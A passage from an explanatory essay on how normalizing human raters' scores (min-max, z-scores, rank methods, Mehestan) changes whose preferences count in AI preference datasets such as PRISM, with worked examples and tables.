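For example, a lenient reviewer would give the better item 9 and the worse one 8, while a harsh reviewer would give them 4 and 2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 9 and 2, and the rule chooses correctly 94% of the time. If the harsh reviewer gets it, the scores are 4 and 8, and the rule chooses correctly only 10% of the time. The average across the two assignments is 51.9%, slightly better than chance. The rule works because both reviewers would score the better item higher, so whenever one assignment produces a misleading gap, the other produces a larger gap in the right direction.

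Wang and Shah extend the method to rankings of many items, where it beats every estimator that uses only the order, if all true rankings are equally likely beforehand. The advantage is small, and the method loses accuracy when reviewers are well calibrated. It also needs careful reviewers, since in quick online tasks people's ratings may not even agree with their own rankings.

The result has limited bearing on Ana and Ben because it assumes that every item has one true quality, which all reviewers perceive and then distort. Ana and Ben disagree about which response is better, so there is no true order to recover. Wang and Shah give a good reason not to throw away the ratings when judging whether a medical answer is accurate, but they leave open which weights to use when combining conflicting values. Their paper also includes a warning about normalizing scores, the alternative to ranks, from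 John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine-learning conference in 2012. He tried it on reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

### Putting strength back

Several recent methods try to keep the convenience of comparisons while recovering how strongly people feel, but many have to normalize again to do it.

Developers can ask participants whether a response is slightly or significantly better than another. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two ways to use the answers. A developer can require a larger difference in reward for stronger preferences, or replace the label "win" with a number between 0 and 1. *UltraFeedback* (2023) derives the required difference from the gap between two ratings, and rescales these gaps to lie between 0 and 1 because different datasets use different scales. This rescaling doesn't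 adjust for differences in how individual participants use the same scale.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one model. The model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose position it estimates from the data. In simulations with a fixed budget, collecting both kinds of judgment worked better than collecting either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. Ratings take little effort but bunch up at the top of the scale, where comparisons can separate the items. The model has one neutral point for all ratings, so if Ben and Chen had rated different responses, Ben's generosity would raise the estimated quality of the ones he rated.

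*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of a preference from response time, since quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. Because some people are faster than others, it compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those from one participant. It sorts the judgments in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in reward. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. The method applies a rank transform to preference strength, so it can show which of Ana's preferences are strongest but not whether Ana cares more than Ben.

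Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps. When a vote is split evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions, and one comparison per person can't distinguish the two. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of opinions in some models, given certain conditions on the population. To link each person's answers, a developer may only have to keep participant identifiers that would otherwise be dropped from the dataset.

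The most direct way to measure how strongly people prefer one response to another is to ask them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports a dataset of over 25,000 judgments in which five participants stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another. This took them only about 6% to 10% longer than plain comparisons. The paper argues that plain comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts. For example, correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake may each win nearly every vote, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat them as equally important.

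In one experiment, participants chose between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts people said they would pay favored the model participants preferred in 90% of 401 cases, versus 83% for training on comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, and people often misjudge what they would really pay.

Money could serve as the outside good that Caradonna and Raines need for a common unit, if an extra dollar were worth the same to everyone. But the paper divides each participant's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which removes any evidence that one of the five participants cared more than the others. This loss is acceptable because the goal is to estimate only the developer's preferences, and the participants serve as sources of information about them.

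## How the set of rated responses changes each person's weight

A participant's range, standard deviation and ranks all depend on which responses they saw. A developer generates those responses and decides which to show, unlike in an election, where candidates put themselves forward. The developer therefore helps set everyone's weight, probably without meaning to.

### A response that nobody likes

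Suppose the developer adds a response E, a string of gibberish that Ana, Ben and Chen all rate 0. Their ratings of A to D stay the same.

| | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range without E | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Range with E | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Standard deviation without E | 41.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation with E | 42.8 | 26.7 | 18.8 |

Ana had already given D a 0, so her range doesn't change. Ben's min-max weight falls to a seventh of what it was, and Chen's to a fifth.

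| Totals | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max without E | 1.00 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.00 | | B |
| Min-max with E | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 0 | B |
| Z-scores without E | −2.07 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 | | C |
| Z-scores with E | 1.78 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 0.34 | −4.93 | B |
| Borda count without E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | D |
| Borda count with E | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 | D |

Under min-max, B wins both times, but A rises from last place, a full point behind D, to a close second. Under standardization, the winner changes from C to B. Ben's ratings of A, B, C and D are spaced the same way as Chen's, so only the average of their two weights matters for the order of those four. The ratio of that average to Ana's weight falls from 10 to 1.7 under min-max and from 10.7 to 1.9 under standardization. B wins whenever the ratio is between 1.17 and 10.33.

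Without E, the 20 extra points Ben gave every response cancelled out. With E at the bottom of everyone's ratings, min-max divides by each person's highest rating, so Ben's extra points reduce his weight. Chen now has 1.4 times Ben's weight, although the two still agree about A to D.

This may not be a mistake. Without E, Ben's ten-point range could have meant that he had mild opinions or that he used the slider cautiously. His 0 for E shows that he will use the bottom of the scale when he strongly dislikes something, so it is more likely that he doesn't care much about the difference between A and D. On that reading, E gave evidence of how strong his preferences are, and his weight should have fallen. But if the developer had shown E only to Ben, his weight would have dropped sevenfold while Chen's stayed the same, and no difference of opinion would explain why only Ben's changed.

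The raw sum ignores E, because everyone's weight stays at 1.

D still wins under the Borda count, but by half a point instead of a whole one, because Ana's tie between D and E gives D only half a point from her. Adding other responses can change who wins a Borda count. In the earlier example with five people, Y beat X by 7 points to 6, although three of the five preferred X. If the developer had left out Z, which all five rank below Y, X would have won by 3 points to 2.

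### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Results like these violate, or nearly violate, Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, depending on the exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard version, in which the options stay the same while people's opinions change, and the collective ranking of two options may change only if someone's own ranking of those two changes.

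Adding E changes the options, but the condition, read strictly, covers only changes of opinion. A small change to the example produces a strict violation. If E is in the set throughout, and Ana at first rates it 0, Ben 60 and Chen 40, the ranges are 100, 10 and 10, and D beats A by 2.00 to 1.00 under min-max. If Ben and Chen then lower E to 0, A beats D, although nobody has changed a rating of A or D.

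Arrow may have mixed up the two ideas. In his example, a candidate dies after the voters have filled in their ballots, and removing that candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the voters' opinions don't change, so the example doesn't illustrate a condition about changes of opinion. In 1963 Arrow gave another reason, that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. That is a reason to ignore responses that nobody has rated, but Ben's rating of E is as observable as his rating of A.

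The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election. But Arrow's condition also rules out using their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition an unfortunate idea and blames the logical positivism of mid-century economics for it.

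The independence condition also conflicts with the purpose of normalization. In a remark that Dhillon and Mertens quote, Arrow concluded that independence "must be violated" if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences alone, because such comparisons require looking at other options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states the general result that a normalization respecting unanimous preferences can't satisfy independence unless it makes one person a dictator.

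This doesn't make every dependence on other responses acceptable. The strongest practical argument for independence is that rules without it can be manipulated. The political scientist Iain McLean predicts "gross manipulability" for voting methods that drop it. He is referring to manipulation by voters, who can rank a rival option last to help their favourite. In a rating exercise, the developer could also manipulate the result, because the choice of which poor responses to include changes the weights of the people who judge the good ones.

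### Leaving out dominated responses

One way to limit the damage is to ignore dominated responses like E when calculating weights. A response is dominated if some alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) divide each person's utilities by their range over the undominated options only, counting lotteries as options too. They derive this rule from six axioms, including a version of independence that applies to the size of differences between options. Under this rule, adding or removing dominated options doesn't change anyone's weight. They note that Arrow criticized ordinary zero-one normalization for lacking this property and called it "extremely unsatisfactory".

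In the running example, all three participants rate A above E, so E no longer counts towards their ranges. A, B, C and D are all undominated, so the ranges return to 100, 10 and 10, and B wins with 2.06 to C's 2.04, as it did before the developer added E. E still gets a score from each participant, but these scores can fall outside the usual interval from 0 to 1, and E gets 0 from Ana, −6 from Ben and −4 from Chen.

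Gonczarowski and Segev mainly aim to measure how far an option falls short of the best one. They use the average loss per person in these rescaled utilities, which is about 0.35 for A and 0.007 for C.

The protection is fragile because it depends on unanimity. Suppose a fourth participant rates E 100 as a joke and everything else 0. No other response is as good for that participant, so E is now undominated and Ben's weight again falls sevenfold. When hundreds of people rate the same responses, nearly every response will have at least one admirer, so the rule would exclude very little. A developer could instead exclude responses that, say, 95% of participants place last, but somebody would have to choose that cutoff, and Gonczarowski and Segev's axioms wouldn't support it.

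### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer several times in slightly different words. Adding an exact copy of a response can change standardized weights but not min-max weights. If the developer adds a copy of A to the original four responses, Ana's standard deviation barely changes, but Ben's and Chen's rise from 3.9 to 4.3 because they now have two responses at the bottom of their scale. Their weight relative to Ana's drops from 10.7 to 9.8, and the winner changes from C to B.

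The Borda count has the same weakness. Suppose Ana rates E at 1 instead of 0, which places it between C and D in her ranking. C and D then tie with 8 points each. If the developer adds a near-copy of E that everyone ranks next to the original, C wins with 11 points to D's 10. Each version of E widens Ana's gap between C and D by one point but doesn't change Ben's or Chen's, so Ana gains influence over that choice.

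Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons approximately follow the Borda order, so they have the same problem. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard training method is not robust to approximate clones. They call a method robust if a response and its near-copy get nearly the same reward, and if adding the copy hardly changes the reward of any existing response.

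Their remedy is to weight each response by how distinctive it is. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the developer represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, picks points in that space at random, and assigns each one to the nearest response. A response's weight is the share of points it receives, and a comparison between two responses counts in proportion to the product of their weights. A response and its near-copy therefore split roughly the share that either would have had alone. If A, B, C and D each had one share and the two versions of E had half a share each, C and D would tie again.

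This method makes finding and merging duplicates less important, but the developer still has to choose the space and the measure of distance. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only relative to that choice. Two answers that differ by the word "not" might be close together in one space and far apart in another. Exact copies don't affect Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use rewards, but near-copies can change its result no matter how close they are.

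Duplicate prompts can also change a person's weight. Suppose two prompts are equally common and have two possible responses each. One participant cares only about the first prompt and rates its responses 0 and 100. The other feels the same way about the second prompt. A policy picks one response to each prompt, so its value to either participant is 0 or 50, with a standard deviation of 25 across policies. Now split the second prompt into two equally common versions that differ only in punctuation. A policy can treat the versions differently, so its value to the second participant is 0, 25, 25 or 50, and the standard deviation falls to 17.7. Standardizing over policies would then give the second participant 1.41 times the first one's weight. Min-max would still weight them equally, since both ranges are 50. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls this failure of standardization "a big worry",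 because policies can always depend on some irrelevant detail.

### One prompt at a time or all at once

When a participant has rated responses to many prompts, the analyst can calculate a separate weight for each prompt or one weight for all of them. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call these approaches narrow and broad, terms they take from Sen. A narrow method normalizes within each set of options. A broad method equalizes people's average range (or variance), averaging over all the sets that might come up and weighting each set by its probability.

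They prefer broad methods, mainly because a person can care more about some choices than others. Suppose a nurse rates two answers about drug doses 0 and 100, and two poems 50 and 52. Narrow min-max turns both gaps into 1, so the nurse has as much influence over the poems as over the doses. A broad version divides both gaps by the nurse's average range, which is 51 if the two prompts are equally common, so the gaps become 1.96 and 0.04.

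Narrow methods can also produce cycles. Suppose three groups of participants rate the responses J, K and L.

| | Share of participants | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second group | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third group | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are only two responses, any narrow method must give everyone with a preference the same gap, so the result is a majority vote. In these votes, K beats J by 70% to 30%, and L beats K by 70% to 30%, but J beats L by 60% to 40%. A developer who replaced the current response whenever a comparison favoured a new one could cycle through J, K and L forever. If all three pairs are equally likely to come up, a broad method gives everyone the same single weight. The average ratings are then 0.9 for J, 1.0 for K and 1.1 for L, so L beats both J and K, and there is no cycle.

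The running example has no cycle, but it does have a milder inconsistency. Under min-max, D beats B by 2 to 1 if the developer shows participants only those two responses, but B finishes ahead of D when they see all four.

Narrow methods are appealing because they are easy to use. An analyst needs only the ratings at hand, whereas a broad method requires knowing how those ratings compare with the ones a person would give to everything else. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this difficulty because they want to say what makes a decision correct, and they leave open which procedure people should follow in practice. A developer needs such a procedure, and the obvious one is to calculate a single weight from all of a participant's ratings. This also helps to avoid Gustafsson's problem of choices that leave everyone worse off.

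The choice of responses still affects weights under a broad method, because someone must decide which sets of options count and how probable each one is. If the developer includes more questions about drug doses, the nurse's average range rises, and all the nurse's ratings lose weight, including those of the poems. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that someone could rig the result by adding options that could never happen. If one person finds those options extremely good or bad and another barely cares about them, the first person loses weight in every real decision.

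### When people rate different responses

In large rating exercises, each participant sees only a small fraction of the responses, so a weight based on one person's ratings depends partly on which responses that person happened to see. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which everybody has the same preferences. The true values of four responses are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the participants rate the first three responses −3, −2 and 0, which is one point below the true values. The others rate the last three 0, 4 and 6, which is twice the true values plus two.

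Suppose an analyst normalizes each person's ratings and then averages them for each response. In the table, each row is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that the results are comparable.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 1 |
| Average of raw ratings | 0 | 0.222 | 0.556 | 1 |
| Average after min-max | 0 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Average after standardization | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |

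None of the three methods recovers the true values, and both normalizations exaggerate the gap between the second and third responses. Min-max scores the second response 0 for people who saw nothing worse and 1/3 for people who also saw the first response. Adding participants won't correct the error, because it comes from which responses each person rated.

The responses keep their order in this example, but they don't always. To prove that the problem is general, Allouah and colleagues use a case in which the true value of each response is its number. Each person rates responses 1, 2 and one other. Under min-max, the other response gets a 1 because it is the best that person rated, whether it is response 3 or response 300. Every response from 3 upward ties. If one more person rated responses 1, 4 and 10, response 4 would get 1/3 from that person, and its average would fall below response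 3's, although everyone prefers response 4 to response 3.

The proof covers every method that normalizes each person's ratings separately and then combines the results for each response, under mild conditions such as treating all responses alike and not changing the output abruptly when ratings change slightly. As the number of responses grows, the correlation between the results and the true values falls to zero. The analyst needs to know that the person who saw response 300 saw something much better than the person who saw response 3, but can't learn this from either person's ratings alone once a method has removed the scale.

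### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Allouah and colleagues' solution is a four-step algorithm called Mehestan. It uses the responses that two people have both rated to work out how their scales compare.

1. *Min-max rescaling.* The algorithm applies this to each participant's ratings and sets completely flat ones to 0.
2. *Scaling factors.* For every two participants, it looks at the pairs of responses that both rated and that each of them rated differently. It divides one person's gap by the other's and averages the results over those pairs. Each participant's scaling factor is a robust average of these ratios over everyone who shares such a pair with them.
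3. *Shifts.* It compares the scaled ratings of the responses two people share and moves each person's ratings up or down by a robust average of the differences.
4. *Combined scores.* For each response, it takes a median of the adjusted ratings, with the shrinkage toward zero that protects responses with few ratings.

The robust average ignores the extreme part of any value that lies far from the rest. The permitted distance grows with the number of participants, so in a large group the result is usually the ordinary mean.

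To see how the second step works, suppose only Ben has rated E. After min-max, his gap between A and D is 1/7, while Chen's is 1. Ben's ratings would have to be multiplied by 7 to match Chen's gap, and Chen's by 1/7 to match Ben's. Each person is also compared with themselves, which gives a ratio of 1. If the algorithm uses ordinary means, Ben's factor is the average of 1 and 7, which is 4, and Chen's is the average of 1 and 1/7, which is 4/7. Both now have a gap of 4/7 between A and D, so it no longer matters that only Ben rated E.

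In Allouah and colleagues' example with four responses, both groups put a gap of 2/3 between the second and third responses after min-max normalization, so their scales already match and only the difference in shift remains.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group after min-max | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | |
| Second group after min-max | | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| First group after the shift | −1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | |
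| Second group after the shift | | 1/6 | 5/6 | 7/6 |

The first group's ratings of the shared responses were higher than the second group's by 1/3, so the first group's ratings move down by 1/6 and the second group's move up by 1/6. The groups then agree, and stretching the final scores to run from 0 to 1 gives exactly the true values.

### A cap on each participant's effect

The shrinkage in the last step keeps any one participant from moving a score by more than L, a number the developer chooses. Mehestan extends that guarantee to the whole procedure, so ten malicious participants can move a score by at most 10L. Because one person's ratings can affect the scaling factors, the shifts and the final scores, the algorithm uses a cap of L/7 in each of these steps to keep the total below L.

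A lower cap requires more participants. Allouah and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers unanimous preferences exactly if each response has more than

(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

ratings, where the gaps are the differences between the true values, leaving out ties. In the example with four responses, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so at L = 0.1 each response needs more than 1,280 ratings. Fewer may be enough in practice, but many preference datasets have only about three.

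Allouah and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with 150 participants and 300 responses. All honest participants had the same underlying preferences but used different scales, and each rated a random selection of responses. To make the selection unfair, they then removed ratings of the best fifth of the responses from half the participants and ratings of the worst fifth from the other half. They measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the true values.

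With enough ratings per person, Mehestan recovered the preferences, while taking the median of min-max ratings did not. With very few ratings per person, the median did better, because too few participants had rated the same responses for Mehestan to compare their scales. In another test, honest participants rated about 8% of the responses (24 each), while malicious ones gave the same random scores to all 300. A cap of 0.1 made Mehestan much more resistant to these attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there were none. Without a cap, it did badly because the attackers could distort everyone's scaling factors.

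These simulations test only whether the algorithm can recover preferences that everyone shares. When people disagree, the ratios are harder to interpret. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen rate only A to D, and Ana raises B from 86 to 99. Her rescaled gap between A and B shrinks to 0.01, while Ben's and Chen's are both 0.6, so that pair of responses alone produces a ratio of 60. With ordinary means, Ana's scaling factor rises from 1.2 to 7.4, while Ben's and Chen's stay below 1.2. The algorithm treats her near-tie as a sign that she compresses the scale, but she may simply like both responses.

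The cap would prevent this jump, since at L = 0.1 three participants can move a scaling factor by only about 0.02. The median in the last step also reduces the effect of stretched ratings, but it discards strength of preference. Ben and Chen agree about everything, so without a cap the median matches them on every response, and D wins however strongly Ana feels.

Mehestan therefore makes each person's weight depend on other participants as well as on the choice of responses. This violates the separability condition behind relative utilitarianism and creates a new way to cheat. Allouah and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could try to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent appears nearly indifferent. The attacker would give almost equal ratings to the responses the opponent has rated and use the ends of the scale only for other responses. The cap limits this attack but can't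 rule it out.

The method also needs people to rate some of the same responses. In the PRISM data, participants typed their own prompts, so two people would seldom have rated the same text. Without any overlap, every scaling factor stays at 1 and every shift at 0, leaving only min-max normalization. A developer who wants to compare people's scales would have to give everyone a few of the same responses to rate when collecting the data. The choice of those responses would affect everyone's weight.

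## What AI rating data show about the effect of normalization

### Harsh raters and badly served raters

Suppose one PRISM participant rates most responses around 75 and another rarely goes above 20. Kirk and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the low ratings. The second participant may use the slider harshly, in which case normalizing corrects for a habit. Or they may come from a community whose prompts every model handles badly, and normalizing would remove the evidence of that. Both explanations would produce the same ratings, so we can't tell from the PRISM data which is right.

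Whether subtracting each rater's average rating loses useful information depends on what the ratings are for. If everyone has rated the same models, a rater's low average cancels out of every comparison, so a developer who only has to pick one of the models doesn't need it, but one who wants to know whom the models serve worst does. Adjusting for spread is more of a problem. If every model fails someone about equally, their ratings will be close together as well as low, and dividing by that small spread turns slight differences between poor responses into strong preferences.

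Some evidence suggests that the same groups fare worse with every model. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared Europeans' answers to survey questions with the answers of ten language models. The models' average agreement with respondents ranged from 0.581 to 0.745 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the groups that fell below a model's average were similar across models. Response style still affects this measure, though, because it uses the distance between two answers on a scale. Someone who habitually picks the extremes will look badly matched to a model that gives moderate answers.

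A narrow range can also come from inattention. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had Americans rate pairs of responses to PRISM prompts, either as text or as speech. In one follow-up group of 22 listeners, ten (45%) had ratings with a standard deviation below 10 points, compared with 13–15% of people in the comparison groups. When the researchers split these listeners by speed, the responses explained none of the variation in the faster half's ratings, while the slower half resembled other listeners. Standardization, which uses only the ratings, would have given the fast listeners full weight and amplified their noise.

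### How PRISM participants used the slider

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM ratings in late 2023, using 21 models. After the opening turn, each participant continued the conversation with their favourite model, which produced two responses per turn. Ratings in these later turns were higher and closer together. Standardizing all of a participant's ratings therefore gives that person a different weight than standardizing only their opening-turn ratings, and the difference depends partly on how long their conversations were.

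Most participants used more than half of the slider in their opening turns. If two people's ranges are both between 50 and 99 points, their min-max weights differ by less than a factor of two, so a tenfold difference like the one between Ana and Ben is probably unusual in these data.

The dataset contains 40 cases in which different people rated the same response to the same prompt. Their highest and lowest ratings differed by 35.4 points on average. In 44 other cases, one person rated the same text more than once, and the ratings differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. This contrast is weaker evidence of disagreement between people than it looks, because many of the shared texts were greetings. Three participants rated one chatbot's reply to "Hello" 1, 24 and 100, though their values probably didn't differ that much over a greeting.

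The 5.8-point figure may also make people look more consistent than they are, because nearly all of these duplicates were identical replies from two models, shown side by side. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the whole dataset for repeats and found a participant who had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 repeats they examined differed by an average of 35 points, but they had selected only repeats that differed by at least 15, so we can learn little about typical participants from that average.

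PRISM's broader figures on rating consistency are hard to reconcile. Among 683 pairs of similar prompts, a fifth of the ratings differed by 15 points or more, and the average difference was 23.7. Since the other four-fifths differed by less than 15 points, that fifth would need to differ by at least 59 points on average to produce an overall average of 23.7. PRISM therefore gives a good estimate of how precisely people can place the slider at one moment, but a poor estimate of how stable their ratings are over time.

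### Why the model ranking barely changed

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by raw ratings and by each person's z-scores. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 1.0, but because that figure is rounded to one decimal place, up to five of the 210 pairs of models could still be in opposite orders. Agreement across a wider set of methods, including win rates, average ranks and the Elo ratings used in chess, ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. The best and worst models mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved.

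There is good evidence that standardization made little difference to the PRISM leaderboard. The choice of participants mattered more. The top ten models were hard to separate in random samples of 100 people, and one model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall.

The result doesn't carry over to single prompts, and a little algebra explains why. Let xᵢ be participant i's raw rating gap between two options and wᵢ their weight. For N participants,

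Σ wᵢxᵢ = N × (mean weight × mean gap + covariance of weight and gap)

With raw ratings, all weights are equal and the covariance is zero. Normalization can therefore reverse the result only if people with large weights tend to favour the option with the lower raw average, and strongly enough to outweigh the average gap. In the running example, A leads D by an average of 26.7 points and the average min-max weight is 0.07, so their product is 1.87. But the two people with large weights both prefer D, which makes the covariance −2.20. This outweighs the 1.87 in A's favour, so D wins.

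In PRISM, the software chose the models for each opening prompt at random, so cautious and expressive participants saw much the same mix. Each model received about 1,400 ratings. Unless the two groups also preferred different models, the covariance would be close to zero and normalization would not change the models' order. On a single contested prompt, the average gap is also close to zero, so even a small covariance can determine which response ranks first.

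A later experiment shows that a stable leaderboard reveals little about individual judgments. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back to compare four models, and also had GPT-4o play the part of each participant. When shown a participant's real conversations, GPT-4o identified their favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet the models' overall scores from the simulated rankings correlated at 0.99 with their scores from the real ones. This can happen because errors that are unrelated to the models mostly average out.

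### A threshold that acts as a weight

Kirk and colleagues' main leaderboard used only wins, losses and ties. Its scores come from a random walk among the models. At each step, the walk picks a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it. This method works well when some models appear more often than others.

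A response beat another only if its rating was more than five points higher, and otherwise the two tied. Kirk and colleagues recommend a threshold between 5 and 10 points, because people's ratings of identical texts differed by about that much or less. The threshold removes noise, but it also takes influence away from people who rate cautiously. Applied to the running example, with a tie counted as half a win for each side, it changes the Borda count as follows:

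| Gap needed for a win | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | D |
| More than 5 points | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | B |
| More than 10 points | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |

At a threshold of 10, Ben and Chen count as indifferent between all four responses, so Ana alone decides the result. Setting each person's threshold as a fraction of their own standard deviation would avoid this, but it would count more of the noise from people who see little difference.

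### Evidence from single prompts

Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, the dataset has almost no contested prompts on which to test normalization. Broukhim and colleagues collected about nine ratings for each response to 100 of the less controversial prompts. Differences between the responses accounted for only 24% of the variance in individual text ratings. Averaging nine ratings raised the share to 74%, and the standard formula gives about 49% for an average of three, a common number of ratings in preference datasets. This measure counts it as disagreement when one person gives higher ratings overall than another, so it may understate how much people agree about which response is better.

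When the difference between two responses was large, according to AI raters, a single person's rating favored the same winner as the whole panel 76–78% of the time. When the difference was smallest, the figure was 49–52%, about what chance would give. If a prompt with such a small difference has three raters, almost any change in weights could change the winner.

Rescaling can also change the size of an experimental effect. On 30 of the prompts, participants who declared a favourite rated it 31.9 points above the alternative when they had read the responses and 19.0 points above when they had heard them, so the gap was 68% larger for readers. In the rescaled units that Broukhim and colleagues also report, the gaps are 1.44 and 1.13, and the readers' gap is only 27% larger. Readers may have used a wider range of the slider, which would explain much of their apparently stronger preference.

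Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to testing how weighting raters differently affects individual prompts, though they removed people instead of rescaling their ratings. In their dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Dropping the most inconsistent participants reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping them makes a better reward model.

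Standardizing each person's ratings would have removed the 13-point difference without dropping anyone. But "harmful" is an absolute judgment, and the analyst needs a new cutoff for it once standardization has removed the differences between people's average ratings. Normalization is far better suited to judging which prompt is worse than to judging whether either is acceptable.

### Ratings and rankings from the same person

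A rank transform assumes that people would rank items in the same order as they rate them. PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations. The average Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.57, which means that about 79% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. Converting ratings into ranks is therefore a poor substitute for collecting rankings, although some of the mismatch is probably due to carelessness.

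Ratings and rankings put the four models in the same order overall. The top two were a model fine-tuned on each participant's own PRISM ratings and a model fine-tuned on everyone's. Their ratings differed by 1.46 points, which was statistically significant, but the rankings showed no significant difference between them. The rating scale is finer, so it may have detected a small real advantage. But Kirk and colleagues adjusted the PRISM-X ratings only for each person's general level, so participants who spread their ratings widely had more influence on the 1.46-point difference. Repeating the comparison with standardized ratings would show whether the advantage depends on those participants.

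Participants also stated how much they would pay for each model, up to $10 a week. These amounts gave the same order again, and matched the ratings on a person's favourite model 72.3% of the time.

Differences in scale become larger when developers mix human ratings with those of an LLM judge, a language model that rates responses in place of people. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reused the PRISM data and found that participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, a gap of about 28 points. The judge's ratings of the same two sets differed by about 5 points. In a raw average of one person's ratings and the judge's, the person would have more than five times the influence on a typical comparison of this kind. Standardization would reduce that advantage, but the judge's gap is only partly due to its using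 a narrower range of the scale. Participants chose the responses they had rated highest, which made their own gap large, and the judge often ranked the responses differently, which made its gap smaller.

### Response styles and the influence of countries

Countries differ in their opinions, so if people in one country tend to use the whole scale and people in another stay near the middle, weights can easily be correlated with opinions. There is little direct evidence on this from AI ratings. Kirk and colleagues found only "very minor" differences between demographic groups in how PRISM participants distributed their ratings. However, all the participants were English-speaking online workers, which may have hidden larger differences between the populations.

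Developers who do collect ratings across languages sometimes remove such differences before analysis. *QoNext* (2025) gathered 15,768 ratings from more than 70 native speakers of Chinese and English, and converted them to each person's z-scores to eliminate "individual scaling bias". The paper lists this step under data cleaning. If one language group had found the responses worse in general, the conversion would have removed that difference from the results.

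Standardizing by person predictably changes each country's total influence. In a hypothetical example, the country North has 300 participants whose ratings have a standard deviation of 15, and the country South has 100 participants with a standard deviation of 30. Each person rates responses X and Y one of their own standard deviations apart. In North, 180 people prefer X and 120 prefer Y. In South, 30 prefer X and 70 prefer Y.

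| Rule | Share of total spread (North, South) | X's lead in North | X's lead in South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 60%, 40% | 900 | −1,200 | Y |
| Standardized by person | 75%, 25% | 60 | −40 | X |
| Standardized by person, then averaged by country | 50%, 50% | 0.2 | −0.4 | Y |

South has a quarter of the participants but accounts for 40% of the total spread in the raw sum. Standardization makes each country's share of the spread equal to its share of the participants, which favors countries with more participants. In PRISM, the British and American samples had about 300 people each out of 1,500, so those two countries would account for around 40% of the standardized spread however their residents used the slider. For a developer who wants to represent the world's population, recruitment and country weights matter more than the choice between z-scores and raw ratings.

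Whether this is fair to South depends on why its ratings vary so much, so the identification problem also applies to whole countries.

Normalization can't correct a difference in how people understand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. These two people rate different qualities, perhaps very consistently, so rescaling can't make their ratings comparable. Better instructions would help more than any normalization formula. Psychologists have repeatedly found that cultural groups can understand the same survey question differently.

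### Training standardizes the rewards again

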